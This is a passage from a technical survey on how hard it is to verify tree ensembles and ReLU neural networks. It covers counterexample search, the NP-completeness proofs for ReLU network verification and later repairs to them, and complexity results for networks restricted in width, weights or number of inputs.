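The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ encodes the fact that any $u$ below 1 is also below 2. The next four lines make exactly one leaf active and match it to the test results. The last line requires the label to change. The objective is to minimise the squared distance from the starting input, which is 0 if $u$ stays below 1 and $v$ stays at 1 or more. Raising $u$ to 1 adds 1, raising it to 2 instead adds 4, and lowering $v$ below 1 adds another 4. The solution is $p_2 = l_2 = 1$ with every other variable 0, which corresponds to the input $u = 1$, $v = 3$, at distance 1.

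With more trees, each tree gets its own leaf variables, and trees that use the same test share its variable. The label constraint then adds up the leaf values of all the trees. The program grows in proportion to the model, but solving it can still take exponential time. Allowing the test variables to be fractions would make it a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But the solution could then mix half of one leaf with half of another, and the distance it gives is often far too low. In tests by Chen and colleagues on a model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, the average distance to the nearest counterexample was 0.057, while the linear program gave a lower bound of only 0.016.

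### A model that the solver could not finish

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the encoding on their classifiers of handwritten 2s and 6s. For each of 100 test images that all their models labelled correctly, they searched for the nearest counterexample under four distances. The solver found exact answers for the ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4. This ensemble mislabelled only 0.25% of the test images, but it and the random forest were the easiest to fool of all the models compared, including a neural network with a similar error rate.

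Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make the boosted trees harder to fool with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they used a fast approximate search to alter up to 28 pixels in every training image to make the current model do as badly as possible. They then added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, more than 11 million of them over 1,000 rounds. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, but the solver was still searching for an optimal counterexample after a day on a six-core machine.

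Hardening may not be the only reason for this. The new model also needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4, which allows up to 64 leaves per tree instead of 16. Later experiments suggest that robust training doesn't always slow verification. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the average time per image from 23 to 92 seconds for images of 2s and 6s, but lowered it from 4.6 to 2.5 seconds on another dataset. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) reports that ordinary random forests took about as long to check as forests from two robust training methods. The hardened model was more robust than the original only in the number of pixels an attacker had to change, and was easier to fool under the other three distances.

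### Current verifiers

The 2016 encoding is still in use. Gerlach and colleagues ran it with SCIP, an open-source solver, on eight kinds of tree ensemble and six datasets. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. For random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, verification time grew roughly exponentially with both the number of trees and depth. Boosted ensembles were about ten times faster to check than most random forests. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that differences in size explain only part of this gap.

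The largest recent exact results concern sensitivity. Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, encode the question as inequalities over true-or-false variables and let the user trade precision for speed. Varshney and colleagues returned to mixed-integer programs and handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. According to Papernotes' summary of their work, *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, the new encoding is about 5 times faster than the previous best with two labels and about 15 times faster with more than two. Their verifier also looks for counterexamples close to the training data, because a pair of inputs that could never occur in practice is weak evidence about fairness.

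Approximate verifiers give up completeness to save time. Chen and colleagues' version divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs, and finds every overlapping combination of leaves within each group. It then adds up the highest total from each group. This sum is never below the true maximum, but it can exceed it because leaves from different groups may not overlap. If the sum is below zero, no counterexample exists. Merging groups tightens the bound, and merging all of them gives the exact answer but usually takes exponential time. The table gives results for ordinary boosted trees. Distances are the largest change to any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all figures are averages per input.

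| Data | Exact distance | Time | Guaranteed distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.59 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.40 s |
| Particle physics | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

A fast search for counterexamples gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), start from any counterexample and move it closer to the original input by changing which leaf it reaches in one tree at a time. On a model for all ten digits with 200 trees per digit, this took 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver. The counterexamples it found were on average about twice as far away as the nearest ones.

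Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, estimate how much of the input space breaks a fairness rule, rather than only checking whether any input does. Their method maintains an upper and a lower bound on that share, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a guaranteed range.

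## Why checking ReLU networks is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues give their proof for ReLU networks in an appendix to their 2017 paper. As with trees, they build a 3-SAT formula into the model, with one piece for each clause. The trees' threshold tests make every input stand for exactly one assignment, but a ReLU network's output changes gradually with its inputs, and an input of 0.5 is neither true nor false. The proof needs an extra piece to exclude such inputs, and the one in the 2017 paper doesn't work. Sälzer and Lange pointed this out in 2021, along with a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. They repaired both and saw "no reason to doubt" the result itself.

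As before, linear inequalities define both the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, and the problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists.

### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

A gadget is a small piece of a model that imitates one logical operation. Suppose for now that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues use three gadgets:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{not}(x) &= 1 - x \\
\text{or}(q_1, q_2, q_3) &= 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3) \\
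\text{and}(y_1, \dots, y_m) &= y_1 + \dots + y_m
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the "or" gadget contains a ReLU. If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The "and" gadget counts the true clauses, and the specification requires an input for which the output equals $m$, the number of clauses.

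In the running formula, (a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or c), the second clause contains "not a", which is worth $1 - a$. The sum inside its ReLU is therefore $1 - (1 - a) - b - c = a - b - c$. The third clause works the same way, and the whole network computes

$$y = 3 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c) - \max(0,\ a - b - c) - \max(0,\ b - a - c)$$

At (1,1,0) all three ReLUs output 0 and $y = 3$, so the formula is satisfiable. At (0,0,0) the first ReLU outputs 1 and $y = 2$. The tree ensemble needed a large negative leaf because a positive label only required a sum above zero. The network needs no such penalty because the specification requires $y = 3$, and a single false clause makes $y$ smaller than that.

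The ReLUs stop a clause with several true literals from making up for a false one. At (1,0,0), the three clauses have one, zero and two true literals. Without the ReLUs, the network would add these up to get 3, even though the second clause is false. The ReLUs make the third clause count only once, so the total is 2.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

A network accepts any real numbers as inputs, and the gadgets fail on fractions. If every input is ½, every literal also equals ½, whether or not it is negated. The three literals in each clause then add up to 3/2, so every "or" gadget outputs 1 and the network outputs $m$. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones, such as the formula with all eight clauses on three variables.

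The input specification can't exclude these fractions. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so does every point on the straight line between them. A specification that allows both 0 and 1 for a variable must therefore also allow ½. The network has to detect fractions and have an output that indicates them, which the specification can then restrict.

Katz and colleagues try to do this by choosing a small number $\varepsilon$ and adding a gadget for each variable that computes

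$$\max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

They limit $x$ to the range from 0 to 1, require the gadget's output to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and state that this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$, both ReLUs receive −0.4, so the gadget outputs 0, which the specification allows. The output is largest, at $\varepsilon$, when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, and it is zero throughout the middle of the range, so an upper limit of $\varepsilon$ excludes no value of $x$ in that range.

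This breaks the reduction, because the input with every variable at ½ passes all the checks and gives the output $m$. The translated problem therefore always has the answer "yes", whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

The gadget's output is too small in the middle, so a lower limit on the output can exclude inputs there. The 2021 journal version of the Reluplex paper adds one, requiring the output to lie between $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon$, which forces each input to within $\varepsilon/2$ of 0 or 1. Because the inputs may still not be exactly 0 or 1, the specification has to accept a total slightly below $m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a true clause in the running formula gives at least 0.95 and a false one gives at most 0.15. A satisfying assignment therefore gives at least 2.85, and an input with a false clause gives at most 2.15. With more clauses, the small losses from true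 clauses could add up to as much as the loss from one false clause, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below $2/(m+3)$.

Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with one that needs no such tuning:

$$\text{bool}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0,\ x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12$$

The two ReLUs together compute the distance from $x$ to ½. Subtracting ½ gives 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and at no other real number, so the input specification can allow every input. The output specification requires each variable's gadget to output 0 and the clause count to be $m$. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

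*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out the flaw again and offers a third repair, which requires $x - \max(0,\ 2x - 1) = 0$. The left side equals $x$ up to ½ and $1 - x$ beyond it, so it too is zero only at 0 and 1. The table compares all four conditions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ where it applies.

| Gadget | Required output | At 0 | At 0.04 | At 0.5 | At 1 | Allowed values of $x$ from 0 to 1 |
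|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, 0.1 - x) + \max(0, x - 0.9)$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 | all |
| the same | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.1 | up to 0.05, and from 0.95 |
| $\max(0, \frac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \frac12) - \frac12$ | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 1 |

A 2018 attempt at a hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska also has an error in how it converts real numbers to truth values. It uses a number's sign, but Sälzer and Lange point out that adding the same amount to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. A network can therefore meet the specification on real inputs that correspond to no satisfying assignment.

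### Activation patterns as evidence

To be NP-complete, a problem must be in NP as well as NP-hard. Membership in NP requires short evidence that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues propose using the counterexample as this evidence and checking it by running it through the network to see whether the output meets the specification. This is fast if the input has a short description, but they don't explain why it should have one. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

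Shortening the numbers in a satisfying input was easy for trees. In a ReLU network, even a tiny change to the input can change the output, so shortening the numbers could violate a specification that requires an exact output, like the one in the reduction above. With some units other than ReLUs, a satisfying input with short numbers might not exist. For example, if a unit squared its input and the specification required an output of 2, the only satisfying inputs would be $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$, which are both irrational.

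Sälzer and Lange avoid the difficulty by using an activation pattern as the evidence. It takes one bit per ReLU, so it is always short. For a ReLU with incoming sum $z$ and output $y$, the pattern selects one of two sets of linear conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{active:}\quad & z \ge 0, \quad y = z \\
\text{inactive:}\quad & z \le 0, \quad y = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

To check a pattern, a computer combines these conditions for every ReLU with the equations for the network's weighted sums and the inequalities in the specification. The result is a linear program proportional in size to the network and specification combined, and known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. Any solution includes a counterexample input. Conversely, running a counterexample through the network gives a pattern whose linear program has a solution. A sum of exactly zero fits both sets of conditions,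 which is harmless because the ReLU outputs 0 either way.

For example, suppose the specification for the small network that computes $|x|$ allows inputs from −1 to 1, and an output is bad if it is at least ½. The pattern (active, inactive) requires $x \ge 0$ and makes the output equal to $x$, so its linear program has solutions, such as $x = 0.7$. The pattern's two bits are the evidence that a counterexample exists. If instead only outputs of at least 2 are bad, the same pattern requires $x \ge 2$, which is outside the input range. The pattern (inactive, active) requires $x \le -2$, which is also outside the range. The other two patterns force $x = 0$ and an output of 0. All four linear programs are infeasible, so the network is safe.

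To prove safety this way, a verifier has to rule out every pattern. This takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed.

The 2021 journal version of the Reluplex paper still uses the input as evidence and gives no bound on its length. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, derived a bound from their own proof. By a standard theorem, if a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimal solution, then it has an optimal solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Applied to the linear program for the right pattern, the theorem gives a counterexample with a short description. The evidence that Katz and colleagues proposed is therefore adequate, provided that the counterexample is well chosen and the network's weights are rational.

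Numbers can still get longer as networks get deeper, but only moderately. If each of $k$ hidden layers doubles a positive input $x$, the output is $2^k x$. For an output of 1, the input must be $1/2^k$, which takes about $k$ binary digits to write.

The 2022 paper also extends membership in NP from ReLUs to every piecewise linear activation function, meaning one made of finitely many straight pieces. The evidence then records which piece applies at each unit. Functions that jump can require strict inequalities, which an ordinary linear program cannot express. A step function, for example, outputs 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, so its first piece applies only if $z < 0$. Sälzer and Lange add a variable that measures the gap between the two sides, make the gaps as large as possible, and accept the solution only if every gap is above zero.

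Sälzer and Lange point out that the usual mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network, which uses a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each ReLU, needs an upper and a lower bound on the sum entering each ReLU. Such bounds may not exist unless the specification limits every input, so a mixed-integer program like the one for tree ensembles may not be a simpler way to show membership in NP.

Specifications can also contain "or" without taking the problem out of NP, because the evidence can include which alternative holds. This covers local robustness with more than two labels. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves more generally that it is NP-complete to decide whether numbers exist that satisfy a given combination of conditions on ReLU networks, joined by "and" and "or". The conditions can involve several networks or several inputs, as in asking whether two different inputs can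 give the same output. Deciding the corresponding statements about all inputs is coNP-complete.

### A network with one hidden layer

The repaired reduction produces a network with several layers and one output for each variable, plus one for the clause count. Some of its hidden units output a weighted sum without applying a ReLU. Two ReLUs can replace each of these units, since $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$, so the result also holds for networks whose hidden units are all ReLUs.

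Sälzer and Lange then compress the construction into a network with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, it computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - x_i\right) + \max\left(0,\ x_i - \tfrac12\right)\right] - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\ 1 - s_j\right)$$

where $s_j$ is the sum of the three literals in clause $j$. The hidden layer has two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause. The specification limits each input to the range from 0 to 1 and asks whether $y$ can equal $n/2$.

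The running formula has three variables and three clauses, so its network has nine ReLUs and the target output is 3/2. The three clause ReLUs are the same as before:

$$\max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c), \quad \max(0,\ a - b - c), \quad \max(0,\ b - a - c)$$

At (1,1,0), each variable differs from ½ by ½, so the variable ReLUs contribute 3/2. The sums inside the clause ReLUs are −1, 0 and 0, so nothing is subtracted and the output is 3/2. At (0,0,0), the variable ReLUs again contribute 3/2, but the first clause ReLU subtracts 1, so the output is 1/2. At (½,½,½), the input on which the 2017 reduction failed, the clause ReLUs and variable ReLUs are all 0, so the output is 0.

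| Input (a, b, c) | Variable ReLUs | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fractional inputs cannot reach the target. Between 0 and 1, a variable's two ReLUs contribute at most ½, and only at 0 and 1 themselves. The clause ReLUs can only subtract from the output. The output is therefore at most $n/2$, and it reaches $n/2$ only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

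Without the limits on the inputs, the network could hit its target for an unsatisfiable formula. For example, adding the clause (a or b or d) to the unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on a, b and c gives a formula with four variables, so the target is 2. If d could be 2, its ReLUs would contribute 3/2 instead of ½. With a, b and c at 0 or 1, their ReLUs would contribute 3/2 in total, and exactly one of the eight clauses would be false, which subtracts 1. The new clause would be true because of d, so the output would be 3/2 + 3/2 − 1 = 2.

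The maximum output is $n/2$ for a satisfiable formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables, the output is at most $n/2 - 1$ for every allowed input, including fractional ones. Rounding each input value to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Let $\delta$ be the total distance that rounding moved this clause's three variables. All three of its literals round to 0, so they added up to $\delta$ before rounding, and the clause ReLU subtracts at least $1 - \delta$. The variable ReLUs fall short of $n/2$ by at least $\delta$, so the output is at most $n/2 - \delta - (1 - \delta) = n/2 - 1$.

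This gap of 1 means that the reduction doesn't depend on the output reaching an exact value. It also extends the result to local robustness. Suppose the network labels an input positive if the output is at least $n/2 - 1/2$ and negative otherwise. The input with every variable at ½ gives an output of 0 for every formula, so its label is negative. The allowed inputs are exactly those within ½ of this point in every variable. The network is therefore locally robust at this point, for distance ½, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. As with trees, rescaling the inputs can make this distance arbitrarily small, so a small distance alone doesn't make the check easy.

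The same network also shows how an activation pattern serves as evidence. At (1,1,0), a and b are above ½, c is below it, and all three clause ReLUs are inactive. With this pattern fixed, the output becomes a linear formula:

$$y = \left(a - \tfrac12\right) + \left(b - \tfrac12\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - c\right) = a + b - c - \tfrac12$$

Setting $y = 3/2$ gives $a + b - c = 2$. Every variable lies between 0 and 1, so the only solution is $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and solving the linear program recovers the satisfying assignment from nine bits. Suppose instead that the pattern puts all three variables below $1/2$ and still makes every clause ReLU inactive. The output would then be $3/2 - a - b - c$, which reaches $3/2$ only if all three variables are 0. But the first clause ReLU is inactive only if $a + b + c \ge 1$, so this linear program has no solution.

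*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses a variant with two hidden layers that works without any limits on the inputs. It converts each variable $x$ into separate values for its two literals:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true literal:}\quad & 2\max\left(0,\ x - \tfrac12\right) - 2\max(0,\ x - 1) \\
\text{negated literal:}\quad & 2\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 - x\right) - 2\max(0,\ -x)
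\end{aligned}
$$

The value of the literal $x$ is 0 up to $x = ½$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. The value of $¬x$ is 1 up to $x = 0$, falls to 0 at $x = ½$ and stays there. In the 2017 gadgets, a variable at ½ gave both of its literals the value ½. Here both get 0, and an input of 2 gives the same values as an input of 1. On inputs of 0 and 1, the network outputs the number of true clauses, and any other input gives an output no higher than that of the assignment it rounds to. The maximum over all real inputs is therefore the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy, which is 3 for the running formula and 7 for the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses.

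### Formulas as tests for verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs, and their wrong answers are hard to catch on trained networks because often nobody knows the right ones. A network built from a formula doesn't have this problem if whoever generates the formula already knows whether it is satisfiable.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* turns the reduction into 96 test cases, half of them safe and half unsafe, for tools that analyse neural networks as ordinary C programs. To produce a satisfiable formula, the generator picks an assignment and then adds random clauses that this assignment makes true. To produce an unsatisfiable one, it starts with the contradiction "a and not a". It then repeatedly replaces a clause with two copies, one with an extra variable and the other with that variable's negation. For example, "a" becomes "(a or b) and (a or not b)", which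 is true only if a is true, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. The clauses can have any length, which the "or" gadget handles without change. The formulas have between 5 and 144 variables and up to six clauses per variable, so the largest network has 1,152 ReLUs in its single hidden layer.

These networks use a separate output for each of the two conditions instead of adding them into one. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause ReLUs, and the second is the sum of $x - \max(0,\ 2x - 1)$ over the variables. A counterexample must give exactly 1 and 0. For the running formula, (1,1,0) gives (1, 0) and (0,0,0) gives (0, 0). The input (½, ½, ½) gives (1, 3/2), so it is ruled out by the second output even though the first has the required value.

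Edoardo Manino proposed a similar set of tests for the annual contest between neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. As in Sälzer and Lange's construction, the layer has one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. A verifier that reports "safe" for any of the 50 satisfiable formulas is unsound.

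## Restricting the size and shape of the network

The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula has only one hidden layer, the minimum for a ReLU network, but it gets wider and needs more inputs as the formula grows. Training would also be unlikely to produce its odd mix of weights and biases. Verification is still NP-complete under any one of four restrictions: simple weights, few connections, narrow layers or few inputs. Limiting both depth and the number of inputs makes verification easier, but only when there are very few inputs.

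### Three different weights

The knapsack problem, which makes some ensembles of stumps hard to check, becomes easy when its numbers are coarse. But Sälzer and Lange prove that verifying ReLU networks stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is $-c$, $0$ or $d$. This holds for any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$.

The construction is easiest to follow with the values −1, 0 and 1. A variable is now 1 if true and −1 if false. To exclude everything else, the network computes

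$$1 - \max(0, -x) - \max(0, x) = 1 - |x|$$

for each variable, and the specification requires the result to be 0. Further units turn each literal into −1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If $s$ is the sum of a clause's three literals, the clause gadget is

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 + s)$$

In the running formula, all three literals of the clause (not a or b or c) are false when a is true and b and c are false, so $s = 0$ and the gadget outputs 0. Making b true changes $s$ to −1 and the output to 1.

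For other values of $c$ and $d$, the gadgets need constants such as $dc^4$, which are not among the three permitted numbers. The network produces them by passing $d$ through a chain of units that each multiply by $-c$.

A weight of zero means that two units are not connected. Sälzer and Lange can also do without zeros, using only $-c$ and $c$. They duplicate each unit, so that the pair's outputs cancel when one has a weight of $c$ into a later unit and the other has $-c$. This version needs a specification that ties some inputs to others, whereas the three-value version only needs a separate condition on each output. Engineers often store weights in a few bits to save memory, but this doesn't make the worst case easier to verify.

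### One or two connections per ReLU

In the original reduction, each clause ReLU combines three literals. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is still NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight. They move the clauses into the specification and use ReLUs only to check that each variable is 0 or 1. Each clause gets an output that simply adds up its literals, and the specification requires every such output to be at least 1. For the running formula, these outputs are

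$$a + b + c, \qquad (1 - a) + b + c, \qquad a + (1 - b) + c$$

They equal 2, 1 and 1 at (1,1,0), which satisfies the formula, and 0, 1 and 1 at (0,0,0), which does not.

The 2022 version of this proof contains a small error. It adds the 0-or-1 checks for all the variables into one output and requires the total to be 0. The check gives −½ for a variable at ½ and +½ for a variable at 3/2, so two invalid values can cancel. The 2021 version prevents this by using a separate output for each variable.

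The hardness here comes from placing many conditions on the same inputs. Suppose instead that the network has one hidden layer and one output, and each input has its own range. If each ReLU depends on only one input, the output is a sum of single-input functions. A verifier can find the extremes of each function separately, much as it does for stumps when a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any input.

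With two inputs per ReLU, even one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. Sälzer and Lange left a case of this kind open in 2021, but a short argument from the maximum-cut problem settles it. That problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that at least $K$ links run between the groups, and it is NP-complete. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each point, and let it compute

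$$y = \sum_{\text{links } i,j} \left[\max(0,\ x_i - x_j) + \max(0,\ x_j - x_i)\right] = \sum_{\text{links } i,j} |x_i - x_j|$$

If every input is 0 or 1, $y$ counts the links between the two groups. Fractional inputs cannot give a larger $y$, because each can be moved, one at a time, to 0 or 1 without lowering $y$. The output can therefore reach $K$ if and only if a suitable division exists. For three points that are all linked, the maximum is 2, reached for example at (1,0,0). This network has no biases, and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

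### Four ReLUs per layer

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four ReLUs in each hidden layer, provided that depth can grow. A narrow network cannot evaluate all the clauses of a formula in parallel, so it has to store the whole assignment in a few numbers and work through it layer by layer.

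One number between 0 and 1 can store a string of bits in its base-4 digits, with 1 for false and 3 for true. The string "true, false, true" becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges gives a ReLU network room to change its output gradually from false to true. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number even though their first digits differ.

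As in the earlier reductions, some allowed inputs don't represent any assignment. For example, 0.6 is invalid because its first digit in base 4 is 2. No ReLU network can convert a whole range of inputs into valid codes, because its output changes continuously and the valid codes are separate points. Bournez and colleagues instead use one of the four numbers as an error flag, which starts at 0, rises if the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The specification requires the flag to be 0 at the end.

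The other three numbers are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Such a machine can check a proposed answer to any problem in NP in polynomially many steps. A narrow network with polynomially many layers can do the same, so deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-hard.

Networks with one ReLU per layer (width 1) are easy to verify because each layer passes on a single number, so the output is a monotonic function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The complexity of verifying networks of width 2 is an open problem. For width 3, Bournez and colleagues cite a companion paper's proof that verification is NP-complete when the inputs are restricted to specially coded numbers.

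### A single input

In 2021, Sälzer and Lange asked whether fixing the number of inputs would make verification easy. The four-input construction shows that it doesn't if depth can grow. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove the same for a single input.

The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly $k$ true variables. The input is a single number whose digits name the true variables. With ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and $k = 3$, the input 472 makes variables 4, 7 and 2 true.

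To read the first digit, the network uses a step at each of 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The step at 400, for example, is

$$\max(0,\ 2(x - 399.5)) - \max(0,\ 2(x - 400))$$

The fourth step is 0 up to 399.5 and 1 from 400 onwards. At 472, four of the nine steps output 1, so their sum gives the digit 4. The network subtracts 400, extracts 7 from the remaining 72 in the next layer, and then extracts 2. Later layers evaluate the formula. An input such as 399.7 produces a fractional digit, but this does no harm because, if no suitable assignment exists, the layers that evaluate the formula give no positive output for any real numbers.

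Tree ensembles with one feature are comparatively easy to verify, because the number of intervals to check is only one more than the number of thresholds. In a ReLU network with one input, each layer can divide every interval from the layer before. One layer of nine ReLUs makes at most 10 intervals, but ten such layers can make up to $10^{10}$.

This also affects models that people choose because they are easy to understand. A neural additive model has a separate network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so the features don't interact. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that deciding whether fixing some continuous features guarantees the label is coNP-complete even for these models. A verifier can treat the features separately, but finding the minimum or maximum of a single network is already intractable. If each feature has only a fixed number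 of possible values, the verifier can try every value of each feature in polynomial time. The paper also reports coNP-completeness for boosted trees with one feature per component, which is difficult to reconcile with the interval count above if the trees use ordinary threshold tests.

### Counting linear regions

The one-input and four-input constructions need more layers for larger problems, while the one-hidden-layer construction needs more inputs. If both the depth and the number of inputs $d$ are fixed, verification takes polynomial time because most activation patterns can no longer occur.

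Take one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and two inputs. Each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane. The lines cut the plane into linear regions, and within each region the activation pattern is constant and the network is a single linear formula. The first line makes two regions. The second crosses at most one earlier line and adds at most two regions, the third adds at most three, and so on. The total is at most

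$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}051$$

although 100 ReLUs have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, conceivable patterns. With $d$ inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and $n$ ReLUs make at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. For a fixed $d$, this grows like $n^d$. The table shows how fast it grows with $d$ for 100 ReLUs, and how long a computer that checked a million regions per second would take.

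| Inputs | Regions, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.005 seconds |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 79 seconds |
| 10 | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 7 months |
| 20 | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | 22 million years |

For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues list the regions layer by layer. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are linear in the network's inputs, so the second layer's ReLUs cut that region along hyperplanes. The algorithm uses linear programs to discard empty pieces, then repeats the process for the next layer. Finally, it solves one linear program for each region and each condition on the output. With $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ ReLUs each, the number of regions grows at most like $n^{hd}$.

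A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each has at most $5{,}051^2$, or about 25.5 million, regions, which is manageable. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, the same bound is about $2 \times 10^{38}$. This is far below the $2^{300}$ conceivable activation patterns but much too large to enumerate.

$d$ counts only the inputs that the specification allows to vary. For example, if a local robustness check allows only two pixels of an image to change, the other pixels are constants and the network effectively has two inputs.

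Bournez and colleagues conclude that the complexity of verification grows with depth rather than width. The bound $n^{hd}$ fits this conclusion for networks with few inputs, because $n$ is the base and $h$ is in the exponent. The conclusion doesn't hold for networks with many inputs, where one wide hidden layer is enough to make verification NP-hard.

### Whether the exponent has to grow

A running time of $n^d$ is polynomial for every fixed $d$, but the exponent grows with $d$. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a power of the input length that does not depend on $k$, where $f$ can be any function. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of ReLUs. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million patterns, so a verifier needs at most about a million linear programs, however many inputs the network has.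 Doubling $n$ doubles a running time of $2^{20} n$ but multiplies a running time of $n^{20}$ by about a million.

Some problems seem to have no such algorithm. The standard example is finding $k$ Facebook users who are all friends with one another, with $k$ as the parameter. Complexity theorists sort problems like this into the W-hierarchy, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each of which contains the previous one. The classes are defined by asking whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates can output true when exactly $k$ of its inputs are true. For W[$t$], the circuits have a fixed depth, and no path through them contains more than $t$ gates with three or more inputs. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in W[1], which include the friends problem, are not fixed-parameter tractable.

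Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer when the parameter is the number of inputs. This makes it at least as hard as the friends problem. The usual reduction from 3-SAT can't show this, because it uses more inputs for longer formulas. They instead reduce from the *multicoloured clique* problem. Each point of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the task is to decide whether one can choose a point of each colour so that every two chosen points are linked. Their network has one input per colour, however many points the graph has.

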